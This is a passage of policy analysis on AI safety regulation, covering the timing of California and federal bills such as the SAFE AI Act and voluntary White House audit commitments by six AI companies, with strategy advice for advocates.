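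Timing matters for either route. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January and a faster start may need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main federal proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and it has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those duties would begin around the end of 2028. Advocates who expect dangerous models before then should push hardest for the emergency power and a shorter delay, even if they must give up some of the later duties.

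Meanwhile, the administration is relying on promises. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is not legally binding. On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

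Advocates can use these deadlines whether or not the companies meet them. If a company misses one, the new Congress would have a concrete reason to make audits compulsory. If all six comply, a law requiring audits would cost them little, and they would find it harder to call the idea unworkable. But full compliance could also persuade officials that no law is necessary, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest. Advocates would therefore do better to ask for the audit law in January than to wait to see how the voluntary audits turn out.
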